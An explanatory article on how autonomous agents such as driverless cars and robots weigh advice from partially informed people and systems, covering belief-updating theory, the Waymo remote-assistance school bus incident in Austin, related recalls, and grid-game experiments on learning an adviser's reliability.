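# Advice to autonomous agents: when guidance from people and external systems with a partial view helps and when it misleads

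## Advice, commands and takeovers

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, such as a driverless car or software that books flights. Many agents get outside guidance while they work, for example from a person watching a camera feed or from another computer system. The source usually has only some of the relevant information. Its guidance can correct an agent that has misread its surroundings, but it can also lead an agent away from a correct choice.

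Human pilots have long dealt with the same problem. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) describe a pilot who is flying low and knows of another aircraft off to the left. An air traffic controller recommends a left turn, which seems like bad advice because it would point the pilot at the traffic. But the recommendation would make sense if there were high ground ahead, so it gives the pilot some reason to suspect terrain that the pilot can't see. The controller may also have missed the other aircraft, in which case only the pilot's own knowledge protects against a collision.

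### Who makes the final choice

The pilot in this story is allowed to refuse. Many services that US controllers provide are suggestions, and the pilot remains responsible. Advice is guidance that the agent may use or reject, and an adviser is the person or system that gives it. The agent must follow a command whether or not it agrees. In a takeover, the outside party stops guiding the agent and operates the controls itself.

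Whether a message is advice or a command depends on whether the agent can decline it, not on the wording. "Turn left" can be either. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes remote support for driverless cars that ranges from telling the vehicle how to proceed to driving it over a video link with a steering wheel and pedals. Nissan's system fell between these: remote staff drew a path around an obstacle and the car then drove it. Such a path is advice if the car's software can reject it, for example because a cyclist has moved onto it, and a command if the software can't.

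Advice, commands and takeovers differ in whose information can prevent a mistake. An agent that receives advice can weigh it against its own evidence. Under a command, the commander's view of the scene determines the action, and the agent's contrary evidence can change it only by reaching the commander in time. In a takeover, the remote person needs an even better view, one good enough to steer by. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that video delayed by more than 50 milliseconds is too old for useful interaction. Commands are still worth having, for emergency stops for example, and they also carry information. An agent ordered to stop for no visible reason has grounds to suspect an obstacle it has not detected.

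Advice can be a fact, such as "the road beyond the bend is closed", an answer to a question from the agent, or a suggested action. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, NTSB, describes a mistaken answer from January 2026, when a Waymo car asked a remote worker whether it was facing a school bus with active signals and the worker said "No". A suggested action leaves out the adviser's reasons, so the agent has to infer them, as the pilot did. This is usually done with a noisy-rational model, which assumes that advisers suggest better actions more often than worse ones.

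### What an adviser can and cannot see

Situational awareness is the standard term for a grasp of what is going on. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things nearby, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do next. In its example, a fighter pilot notices several aircraft, recognises a known attack formation, and from that predicts how the attack will come. A novice may see the same aircraft but get no further than the first level.

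An adviser can fall short at any level. At the first level, taking in data, the cause is often a limited field of view. According to Mutzenich and colleagues, a forward camera gives a remote viewer weaker depth cues than a driver has, and any sound arrives degraded and mixed with control-room noise. Limited attention is another cause. Endsley and Jones cite a review of US airliner accidents in which failures of attention while taking in data accounted for 31% of the accidents that involved pilot error. Delay mostly affects the third level, projection, because the adviser is predicting from an out-of-date picture.

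Missing context is probably the hardest of these to fix with better equipment. A driver has been watching the road for the past ten minutes, while a remote adviser joins without having seen any of it. Mutzenich and colleagues report field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles in which remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle could report that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not report the cause of the problem.

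People and machines can also misread a situation because they lack the concepts to understand it. *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, a checklist that researchers have applied to incidents in anaesthesia, includes both the lack of a mental model and the use of a wrong one. The machine tends to be the one missing the concept. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a contractor directing traffic by hand at a construction site, whose signals a person can read easily but a driverless car probably cannot. In a British trial, a car stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke that its software had classified as a solid object. But a driverless car may also have sensors that detect things people cannot see. Human advice is therefore useful to the car, but risky to obey blindly, because each may notice something the other misses.

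### Belief, and why free information should not hurt

Working out how much weight an agent should give advice requires a model of the agent's uncertainty. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the true state of the agent's surroundings is hidden. The agent holds a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. At each step the agent acts, the state may change as a result, and the agent collects a reward and receives an observation, which may be a poor clue to the new state. It then updates its belief and acts again, aiming for the highest total reward over time. A full POMDP specifies the probability of every change of state and of every observation. Asmar and Kochenderfer add advice to this model by treating each suggestion as one more observation, alongside those from the agent's own sensors.

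In this setting there is a reassuring theorem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a free chance to learn something before it chooses can expect to do at least as well by learning first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back further, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof is short. Write f(j, k) for the payoff of action j in the cases where message k arrives, weighted by the probability of those cases. An agent that hears the message can pick the best action for each one, while an agent that does not must settle on a single action for all of them. And

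Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because the agent that listens could always pick the same action whatever it heard.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell defined one source of information as more informative than another if, whatever the decision, any result attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell's theorem, as Tamuz (2026) states it in *The Value and Cost of Information*, is that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that one could produce it by adding noise to the first. Having no advice is equivalent to having a completely garbled copy, so free advice, however poor, is never worth less than no advice.

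All of this assumes that the agent has the right probabilities. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes the assumption explicit by defining the value of information for an ideal agent with "oracle access" to how messages and states are related. That value is an upper limit for a real robot, which works from estimates and may gain less from the advice or do worse because of it.

### Two corridors

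Suppose a robot reaches a fork where exactly one of two corridors is clear, and it believes with probability 0.7 that the left one is clear. An adviser says "right". Assume first that the adviser is correct 80% of the time, whichever corridor is clear, and that its errors are independent of the robot's own sensors. The robot's initial odds for "left" are 7 to 3. The adviser is four times as likely to say "right" if the right corridor is clear as if the left one is, so the odds become 7 to 12. The robot's belief in "left" falls to 0.37, so it should switch to the right corridor.

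With an adviser who is right only 60% of the time, the same word is just one and a half times as likely if the right corridor is clear. The odds on "left" fall to 14 to 9, a belief of 0.61, so the robot should carry on as planned but with less confidence than before.

| Adviser's accuracy | Belief in "left" after hearing "right" | Success if the robot weighs the advice | Success if it always follows | Success if it ignores the advice |
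|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

A naive follower, an agent that carries out each suggestion without weighing it, does fine with the better adviser. With the weaker one, its success rate falls from 70% to 60%, even though that adviser is right more often than not. In this example, following advice helps only if the adviser is right more than 70% of the time, which is the robot's success rate alone.

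The 60% adviser can still be useful in some cases. Suppose that entering a blocked left corridor delays the robot by two minutes and entering a blocked right corridor delays it by one. Before any advice, the expected delay is 0.6 minutes for going left and 0.7 for going right, so the robot favors left. After the 60% adviser says "right", the expected delay is 0.78 minutes for going left and 0.61 for going right, so the robot should switch. Over many trips, the adviser reduces the average delay from 0.60 minutes to 0.52. The 80% adviser would still be better here, as Blackwell's theorem implies, because reversing its advice at random one time in three produces a 60% adviser.

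### How advice comes to do harm

An agent has to be free to ignore the information it receives. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows this for a cautious agent that cannot settle on one set of probabilities and judges each plan by its worst case. The agent can decline a bet and get nothing, or accept it and win or lose one unit depending on whether a signal matches a hidden factor. It does not know whether the two always match or never do. If it may disregard the signal, it declines and is guaranteed zero. If it must accept on one reading of the signal and decline on the other, its worst-case expectation drops to minus one half. The corridor robot shows the same effect with ordinary probabilities. Its success rate falls by ten points when the 60% adviser's suggestions become commands, even though the information is free.

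The most common failure is misjudging an adviser's reliability. If the robot over-trusts the 60% adviser, taking it for an 80% one, it calculates correctly from that estimate but succeeds only 60% of the time while expecting 80%. Under-trust does as much harm in this example, because a robot that takes the 80% adviser for a 60% one stays at 70% when it could have reached 80%. Under-trust is also harder to notice, since nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent passes up good advice.

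Shared errors are harder to notice. Had the 80% adviser said "left", the robot's belief would have risen from 0.7 to 0.90. But if the adviser was looking at the robot's own camera image and reading it just as the robot's software had, the belief should have stayed at 0.7, because the agreement adds no information. The robot goes left either way, but at 0.90 it might not slow down or take a second look.

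Advice also goes out of date. Suppose the corridors may have been the other way round when the adviser looked, while the robot's 0.7 estimate is current. If the chance of that is more than one in six, the 80% adviser's report is less than 70% accurate about the present, and the robot should no longer change its choice because of it.

A misunderstood question can make the answer misleading, not just less reliable. Suppose an adviser who is right 80% of the time faces the robot and means their own left and right. If the robot takes the answers as its own left and right, it will go the wrong way 80% of the time. No information is lost, though, because a robot that knew about the mix-up could reverse each answer.

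In the original example, the better adviser raises the robot's chance of success by ten percentage points, so the robot should ask only if that gain outweighs the delay and the use of the adviser's time. The weaker adviser isn't worth any delay or effort. Seeking information can also change the payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of a reader who looks up the villain before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and so spoils the novel. Similarly, a car that stops in a live lane to wait for an answer may make the road it asked about less safe.

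Even free information can leave a decision-maker worse off when other decision-makers are involved. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) covers cases in which a player does better with less information, because the others adjust to what that player knows. For example, a human driver and a robot vehicle might approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If the driver knows that a remote adviser will warn the robot as soon as anyone enters, the driver can go first and count on the robot to give way.

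## What a remote adviser sees: assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to advise the cars from a distance. The industry calls this remote assistance, and the car keeps driving itself while it gets help. The staff are partial advisers because they lack some of the information relevant to the car's decision. Much of what the public knows about their work came out in 2026, when a US senator questioned seven companies about it and federal investigators described a case in which the advice was wrong.

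### One request from start to finish

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a car's lane. The car slows down or stops because its software can't tell whether the van is parked or about to move. The software sends a question and images from the car to a remote agent over the mobile network. The agent looks at the scene and replies with a fact ("it's parked"), approval of something the car has proposed, or a suggested way around the van. By then the car's sensors have newer data than the agent saw, and the software decides whether to use the reply.

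In a yes-or-no exchange, the remote adviser doesn't learn how sure the software was before it asked, or what the car will do with each answer. The car receives only a "yes" or "no", with no indication of whether the adviser was confident or guessing in a hurry.

The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If its software misreads a scene with high confidence, the car sends no request, and there is no remote agent watching who might notice the mistake.

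Remote agents can do some things that a car can't. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The car drove itself there and waited for the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports the answers that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox gave to the senator's questions. Nearly every company stressed that its staff do not drive the cars, but Tesla said its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which counts as a takeover.

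### How many advisers, and how far behind they are

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars, and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Those numbers don't show how much help the cars need. If each request took one minute and the agents never paused, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week, or nearly two per ride. The real figure could be far lower, but all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in.

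About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, and the company has told Congress that it has staff in the Philippines. These agents must hold a local driving licence but don't need a US one. Markey's office objects because road rules differ between countries. The objection has some force, because even with perfect video, a person who has never had to stop for an oncoming school bus might not know what its flashing lights require. But agents answer narrow questions, many of which, such as whether a van is parked, hardly depend on road rules.

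The senator also asked about delay. Markey's office published these one-way figures, in milliseconds; a dash means that it gave none.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

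Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Each exchange also includes the delay twice, as the images travel to the remote agent and as the answer travels back. Waymo's total delay is therefore about 0.3 seconds with a US centre and 0.5 seconds with one abroad.

The agent's thinking time is probably much longer than either. In field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues report, remote operators needed 29 seconds to grasp a situation, roughly a hundred times the round trip to a US centre. Answering a yes-or-no question about one object should be quicker but still take seconds. So the gap between 150 and 250 milliseconds matters little for a car that has stopped and is waiting. How much the scene can change during the whole exchange matters more, and so does whether the car looks again before it acts on the answer.

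Remote driving differs from remote assistance because the driver has to keep correcting the car's path from a picture that is always slightly old. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as saying that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote assistance. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph, so Tesla's speed limit reduces the danger. But Tesla did not give the senator a delay figure, so outsiders cannot work out how far its cars travel before the remote driver sees what has happened.

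### The school bus in Austin

In the best-documented case of bad remote advice, an adviser mistakenly answered "No" to a question about a school bus in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account is based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both of its stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The street has two through lanes in each direction with no barrier between them, and Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop as well.

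An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the through lane nearest the middle of the road, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the eastbound lane to the car's right. An agent in Novi replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

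The car's first decision was correct. If it had stayed where it was until the stop arms folded away, it would have obeyed the law after a short wait. The advice led it to abandon that decision for a wrong one, which is the risk that a naive follower runs. But the drivers of the other five vehicles did no better, even though they were on the street.

The NTSB has not said what the agent saw, how long the agent looked, or why the car accepted the answer. There are several possible innocent explanations for the wrong "No", but all are guesses. A still image might catch flashing lights at a moment when they are dark, although it should still show the stop arms if they are in view. The bus may have been small in the picture. The agent may have seen other traffic driving past and concluded that the signals were off. The question also combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle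 was not a school bus or that its signals were not on. Or the agent may have given the wrong answer by accident.

Markey's office raises another possibility, that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This is unproven, and an ordinary delay doesn't fit the known facts well. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's median delay from US centres is 150 milliseconds. An outdated picture would explain the answer only if it showed the bus before its signals came on, yet the car had already stopped for the bus, sent a question and waited while at least one more vehicle went past. A lag of a fraction of a second almost certainly could not have misled the agent in this way, though a video feed frozen for many seconds could have.

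The senator's office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, but the NTSB has not said. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, so it does not obviously explain a mistake made in Michigan.

### Would a car ignore dangerous advice?

All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk, even if the remote worker was looking at stale images. Waymo's wording, as Markey's office quotes it, was more careful: "The ADS can also reject RA suggestions if it deems it appropriate." (ADS is the automated driving system and RA is remote assistance.)

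The Austin incident does not refute Waymo's statement that its system can reject advice, because such a system may still accept bad advice. But passing a bus while children are boarding is dangerous, so the incident counts against the broader assurance that the system will ignore dangerous advice.

This kind of failure is unsurprising because a car can check a suggested path much more easily than an answer to a factual question. If an agent suggests a path that runs into a wall, the car's sensors detect the wall, and the software can reject the path without knowing anything about the agent. Zoox's assurance is quite believable for advice like that. But the car asked about the bus because its own evidence was inconclusive, and it had only that evidence to check the answer against.

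Still, a car in that position can consider how serious a mistake would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car stops and estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and that agents answer this sort of question correctly 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the car's own. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so the odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. Even if agents were right 99% of the time, a car that drove on after a "No" would have about an 8% chance of illegally passing a loading school bus, in order to save perhaps half a minute. On these numbers, the car should stay put and keep looking, whatever the agent says.

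The example assumes that the car has a good estimate of how often agents are right, which it would have to learn from experience. It also assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the car's, which is optimistic when the agent is looking at the car's own images.

Waymo defends remote assistance by saying that the car remains the driver and that agents supply context on request. It also points to its safety record. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is a strong argument for the cars as a whole, but it doesn't show how good the remote advice is. A car could have an excellent crash record even if its agents gave a fair number of wrong answers that happened to do no harm, as in the case of the Austin bus. That single wrong answer doesn't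 establish that agents are often wrong either. To judge that, one would need to know how many questions they answer, which the companies won't disclose.

### What investigators have found since

The NTSB had still not determined a probable cause in the version of its account available in September 2026. This is not unusual, as Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Meanwhile, the investigators have taken on more cases, including one from 25 March 2026 that the Austin radio station Talk1370 covered in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

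The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has been examining the software's role in the school bus problem. Waymo had recalled its cars over the problem a month before the January incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The car in Austin did the same, but after requesting help from a person.

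Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. The Austin school district documented 19 violations in all. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

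In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because citations cover only penalised violations.

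NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how far remote advice is to blame. The software may still set off too early without asking for help. Or the updated software may be more cautious and ask for help, but agents then tell it to proceed. More training for agents would not fix the first problem, and another software update might not fix the second unless it changed how much weight the car gives to an agent's answer. The January incident looks like the second kind, but it is a single case.

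### When no answer comes

A fallback is something an agent can do without advice. Several companies told Markey's office that if a driverless car cannot reach its remote staff in time, its fallback is often to put itself in a "minimal risk condition", typically by moving to the side of the road. It can wait there until the connection recovers.

The senator's office takes this as a sign that the cars rely on timely human information to get through difficult situations. They do rely on it to keep moving in those situations. Whether they also rely on it for safety depends on whether they can stop safely without help, and the senator's office is correct that the companies assume they can. That assumption is reasonable on a quiet street, but a car in a tunnel or on a freeway with no shoulder may have nowhere good to stop.

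This fallback protects the car when no answer arrives. In Austin the connection worked and an answer came, so the car had no reason to use it. The car was already doing the safest thing available, which was standing still. A rule that a remote answer alone cannot release a car from a stop it has made for a school bus would have been more useful there. Under that rule, cars would sometimes wait a long time behind buses with faulty lights, and behind other yellow vehicles that the software had mistaken for school buses.

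### Hand signals and closed lanes

In the same month that NHTSA reopened the school bus question, Waymo recalled its cars twice more. Most of the failures involved cars giving too little weight to instructions from police and road crews right in front of them, whereas the car in Austin had relied too much on a remote person. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet, which had grown to 4,488 vehicles.

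One recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. An officer's signals there are commands, not advice. Rivers describes cars that stopped for police hand signals but failed to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished a software update for this by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

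A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the order to wait still stands. The same conclusion follows from the belief model, because not seeing the officer is only weak evidence that the officer has gone and no evidence that the officer has waved the car on. The car needs to remember the last instruction and follow it until it sees a new one or has good reason to think the old one has lapsed.

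A driverless car should not obey everyone who waves at it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a highway that it may not use. Before obeying a command, the car has to work out whether the person has the authority to give it. A remote agent could plausibly help with this, since people are good at recognising a uniform or a road worker's vest.

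The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. On 6 November, the company updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a construction crew had marked off with cones. The next day, a Waymo car came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

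California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways across the country as a temporary measure, and it was still working on a permanent remedy in late November. The company says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), on an earlier recall over the same problem, gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes it put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure of perception, because the car never registered the cones' warning, so only the second counts as under-trust of the road crews.

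Remote assistance as Waymo runs it is poorly suited to a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one, because the car detects no problem and so doesn't request help. It is also poorly suited to a car that is uncertain at 65 mph, because there is very little time to resolve the uncertainty. The car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and more than 800 metres in the 29 seconds that remote operators needed to understand a scene in the field trials. By then it may have driven past the workers the closure was meant to protect.

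## Reading a suggestion as evidence and learning how reliable its source is

An agent can easily weigh a yes-or-no answer if it knows how often such answers are right. A suggested action, such as "turn left", is harder to weigh because it is neither true nor false. The agent has to work out what the adviser might have seen before it can compare the suggestion with its own sensor readings.

### From an action to the states that would explain it

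In the method that Asmar and Kochenderfer proposed in 2022, the agent works out, for each possible state of its surroundings, how likely the adviser would be to make this suggestion if that state were true. States in which the suggestion makes sense become more probable, and the others less. The pilot who came to suspect high ground reasoned this way. The agent then picks the best action given its new belief, whether or not that is the action suggested.

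In symbols, the agent's new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ p(σ | s′) · p(o | a, s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The agent uses the sum on the right to predict, from its old belief b, how the state has changed after its last action, a. The middle term adjusts that prediction for the latest sensor reading, o. Any POMDP agent does both steps. The first term is added to adjust for the suggestion σ in the same way, and the agent leaves it out when no suggestion arrives. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that its probabilities add up to one.

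The agent rarely knows how a particular adviser would behave in every state, so it needs a stand-in for p(σ | s′). It builds one from its own estimate of how good each action is. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The noisy-rational model, which Asmar and Kochenderfer credit to the psychologist Roger Shepard, makes the chance of a suggestion grow with that value:

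p(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λQ(s, σ)).

The reliability parameter λ sets how strongly the adviser favours good actions. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives an example with three actions worth 5, 4 and 3. If λ is 0, the adviser suggests each action a third of the time. If λ is 1, it suggests them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If λ is 5, it suggests the best action more than 99% of the time.

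Suppose that those values hold in one state and are reversed, to 3, 4 and 5, in a second. The adviser suggests the first action. With λ = 1, that suggestion is about 7.4 times as likely in the first state as in the second, so an agent that gave the first state a probability of 20% should raise it to 65%. With λ = 0 the probability should stay at 20%, and with λ = 5 it should rise to almost 100%.

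λ multiplies differences in reward, so the same λ gives a different accuracy rate in each task. If the three actions were worth 50, 40 and 30, an adviser with λ = 1 would fail to name the best one only about once in 22,000 suggestions. Under this model, therefore, advisers often make small mistakes but hardly ever make large ones. That is doubtful for people, who sometimes press the wrong button whatever the stakes. If an agent used this formula with a high λ and received a suggestion that looked disastrous, it would conclude that the action was almost certainly not disastrous.

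The 2022 paper also tries a simpler "scaled rational" model, which doesn't have this problem. It assumes that for a fixed fraction τ of the time, the adviser names the action that the agent's own policy would choose if the agent knew the true state. The rest of the time, the adviser picks one of the other actions at random, so every mistake is equally likely, however bad its consequences.

### Why the agent shouldn't average the two actions

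Research on shared autonomy, in which a person and software operate a machine together, often uses a more direct method called linear blending. The machine moves to a weighted average of the two parties' choices:

position = (1 − α) × the person's choice + α × the software's choice.

Here the person's input moves the machine directly, so it is partly advice and partly control. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead. The operator steers to pass one metre to its left, and the software steers to pass one metre to its right. Either route is safe, but if the two inputs are averaged equally, the machine drives straight into the pillar.

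In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found this failure by automatically searching for situations in which a joystick-controlled robot arm would go wrong. When the user and the software aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle, blending caused collisions even if the simulated user steered almost perfectly. Another method avoided these collisions by treating the joystick input as evidence about which object the user wanted and letting the robot plan the route. Fontaine and Nikolaidis then reproduced some of the simulated failures on a real arm, with a person at the joystick.

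Blending uses the operator's input too late. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), the software first chooses a single best action without considering the operator, then averages it with the operator's choice. Even a perfect model of the operator would not change the action it chose. An agent that treats the input as evidence uses it before planning, so it chooses one complete route, left or right.

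Blending is still common, and it can be made safer. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, keep the averaging but then apply a filter that corrects movements that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. In a virtual reality test with ten people, blended help without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no help at all. The filter reduced collisions under blending, although people who steered alone with the filter on had the fewest. With so few participants, these are only tendencies. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also note that users prefer blending in simple tasks because it leaves them more control.

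Reading input as evidence can fail too. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis' simulations, the arm sometimes stopped at a bottle in front of the one the user wanted. It had become overconfident that the nearer bottle was the goal, and remained so even as the user kept steering towards the farther one. This happened partly because the cost function made any object close to the arm look like a probable goal. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have had to work against the robot to do it. An agent that treats guidance as evidence therefore also needs a reasonable model of how people produce that guidance.

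### Two games on a grid

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their method on two standard POMDP problems. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent around a small grid. It observes its own position but sees the opponent only when both are in the same cell. The opponent moves away 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. The agent loses a point for each move, earns ten for a successful tag, and loses ten for a failed one.

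In RockSample, a robot explores a grid containing rocks, only some of which are worth sampling. The robot is given their locations but not which ones are good, and its sensor becomes less accurate with distance. Sampling a good rock earns ten points, sampling a bad one loses ten, and leaving the grid earns ten. The RockSample(7,8) version has a seven-by-seven grid, eight rocks and no penalty for using the sensor. RockSample(8,4) has an eight-by-eight grid and four rocks, and deducts a point each time the robot uses the sensor.

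At one point in a Tag game, for example, the agent's belief favoured going north, but the adviser suggested west. After updating its belief with λ = 1, the agent gave more weight to cells on the west side of the grid, and west became its own best move.

The first experiments in 2022 used an all-knowing adviser who made a suggestion at every step. In RockSample(8,4), an agent without advice scored 10.1 on average. A naive follower scored 16.9 and received 8.4 suggestions that differed from its planned action. An agent that read suggestions as evidence with the scaled-rational model scored 16.4 and received only 2.8 such suggestions. Agents with the noisy-rational model scored about the same and received between 4.5 and 5.2.

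The naive follower needs more corrections because it obeys suggestions without updating its beliefs. If the adviser steers it away from a bad rock, it still believes the rock is good and turns back towards it at the next step, so the adviser has to correct it again. The other agents change their belief about the rock and stop heading for it.

These figures count disagreements rather than messages, because the simulated adviser made suggestions throughout. If a human adviser spoke up only on seeing a mistake, the figures would roughly match the number of interruptions. The reduction depends on the task. In RockSample(7,8), reading suggestions as evidence cut disagreements from 15.3 to 6.4 but lowered reward by about one point. In Tag, disagreements fell only from 3.7 to 3.1.

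Simply following suggestions is hard to improve on when the adviser is perfect, so the 2022 paper also tested the agents with some of the good suggestions replaced by random ones. The naive follower's score fell quickly as the share of random suggestions rose. Agents that weighed the suggestions still did better than an agent without advice when more than half of the suggestions were random.

### The price of misjudging an adviser

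Each agent in those experiments used a fixed λ or τ chosen by the experimenters. The 2025 paper measures what happens when that choice is wrong. Its simulated advisers make a suggestion at every step and follow the noisy-rational formula exactly, with a true λ that the agent may or may not know. The table gives average rewards for a poor adviser (true λ of 1) and a good one (true λ of 5).

| Agent | Tag, poor adviser | Tag, good adviser | RockSample(7,8), poor adviser | RockSample(7,8), good adviser |
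|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Naive follower | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Weighs advice, assuming λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Weighs advice, assuming λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns λ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

In both games, the poor adviser made the naive follower do worse than an agent with no advice, but helped an agent that correctly judged the adviser's reliability, so the suggestions did contain useful information. Even a Tag agent that followed only half of the poor adviser's suggestions, at random, scored −12.7, which is worse than ignoring them all.

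In Tag, an agent that took the poor adviser for a good one still gained a little from the advice, scoring −9.7 against −10.7 without it. In RockSample(7,8), the same mistake cut its score from 21.6 without advice to 15.0. This is probably because mistaken beliefs last longer in RockSample. The opponent in Tag keeps moving, so the agent is never sure for long where the opponent is. A rock doesn't change while the robot travels towards it, and a robot that is already confident that a rock is good has little reason to check it with the sensor before sampling it, which loses ten points if the rock is bad.

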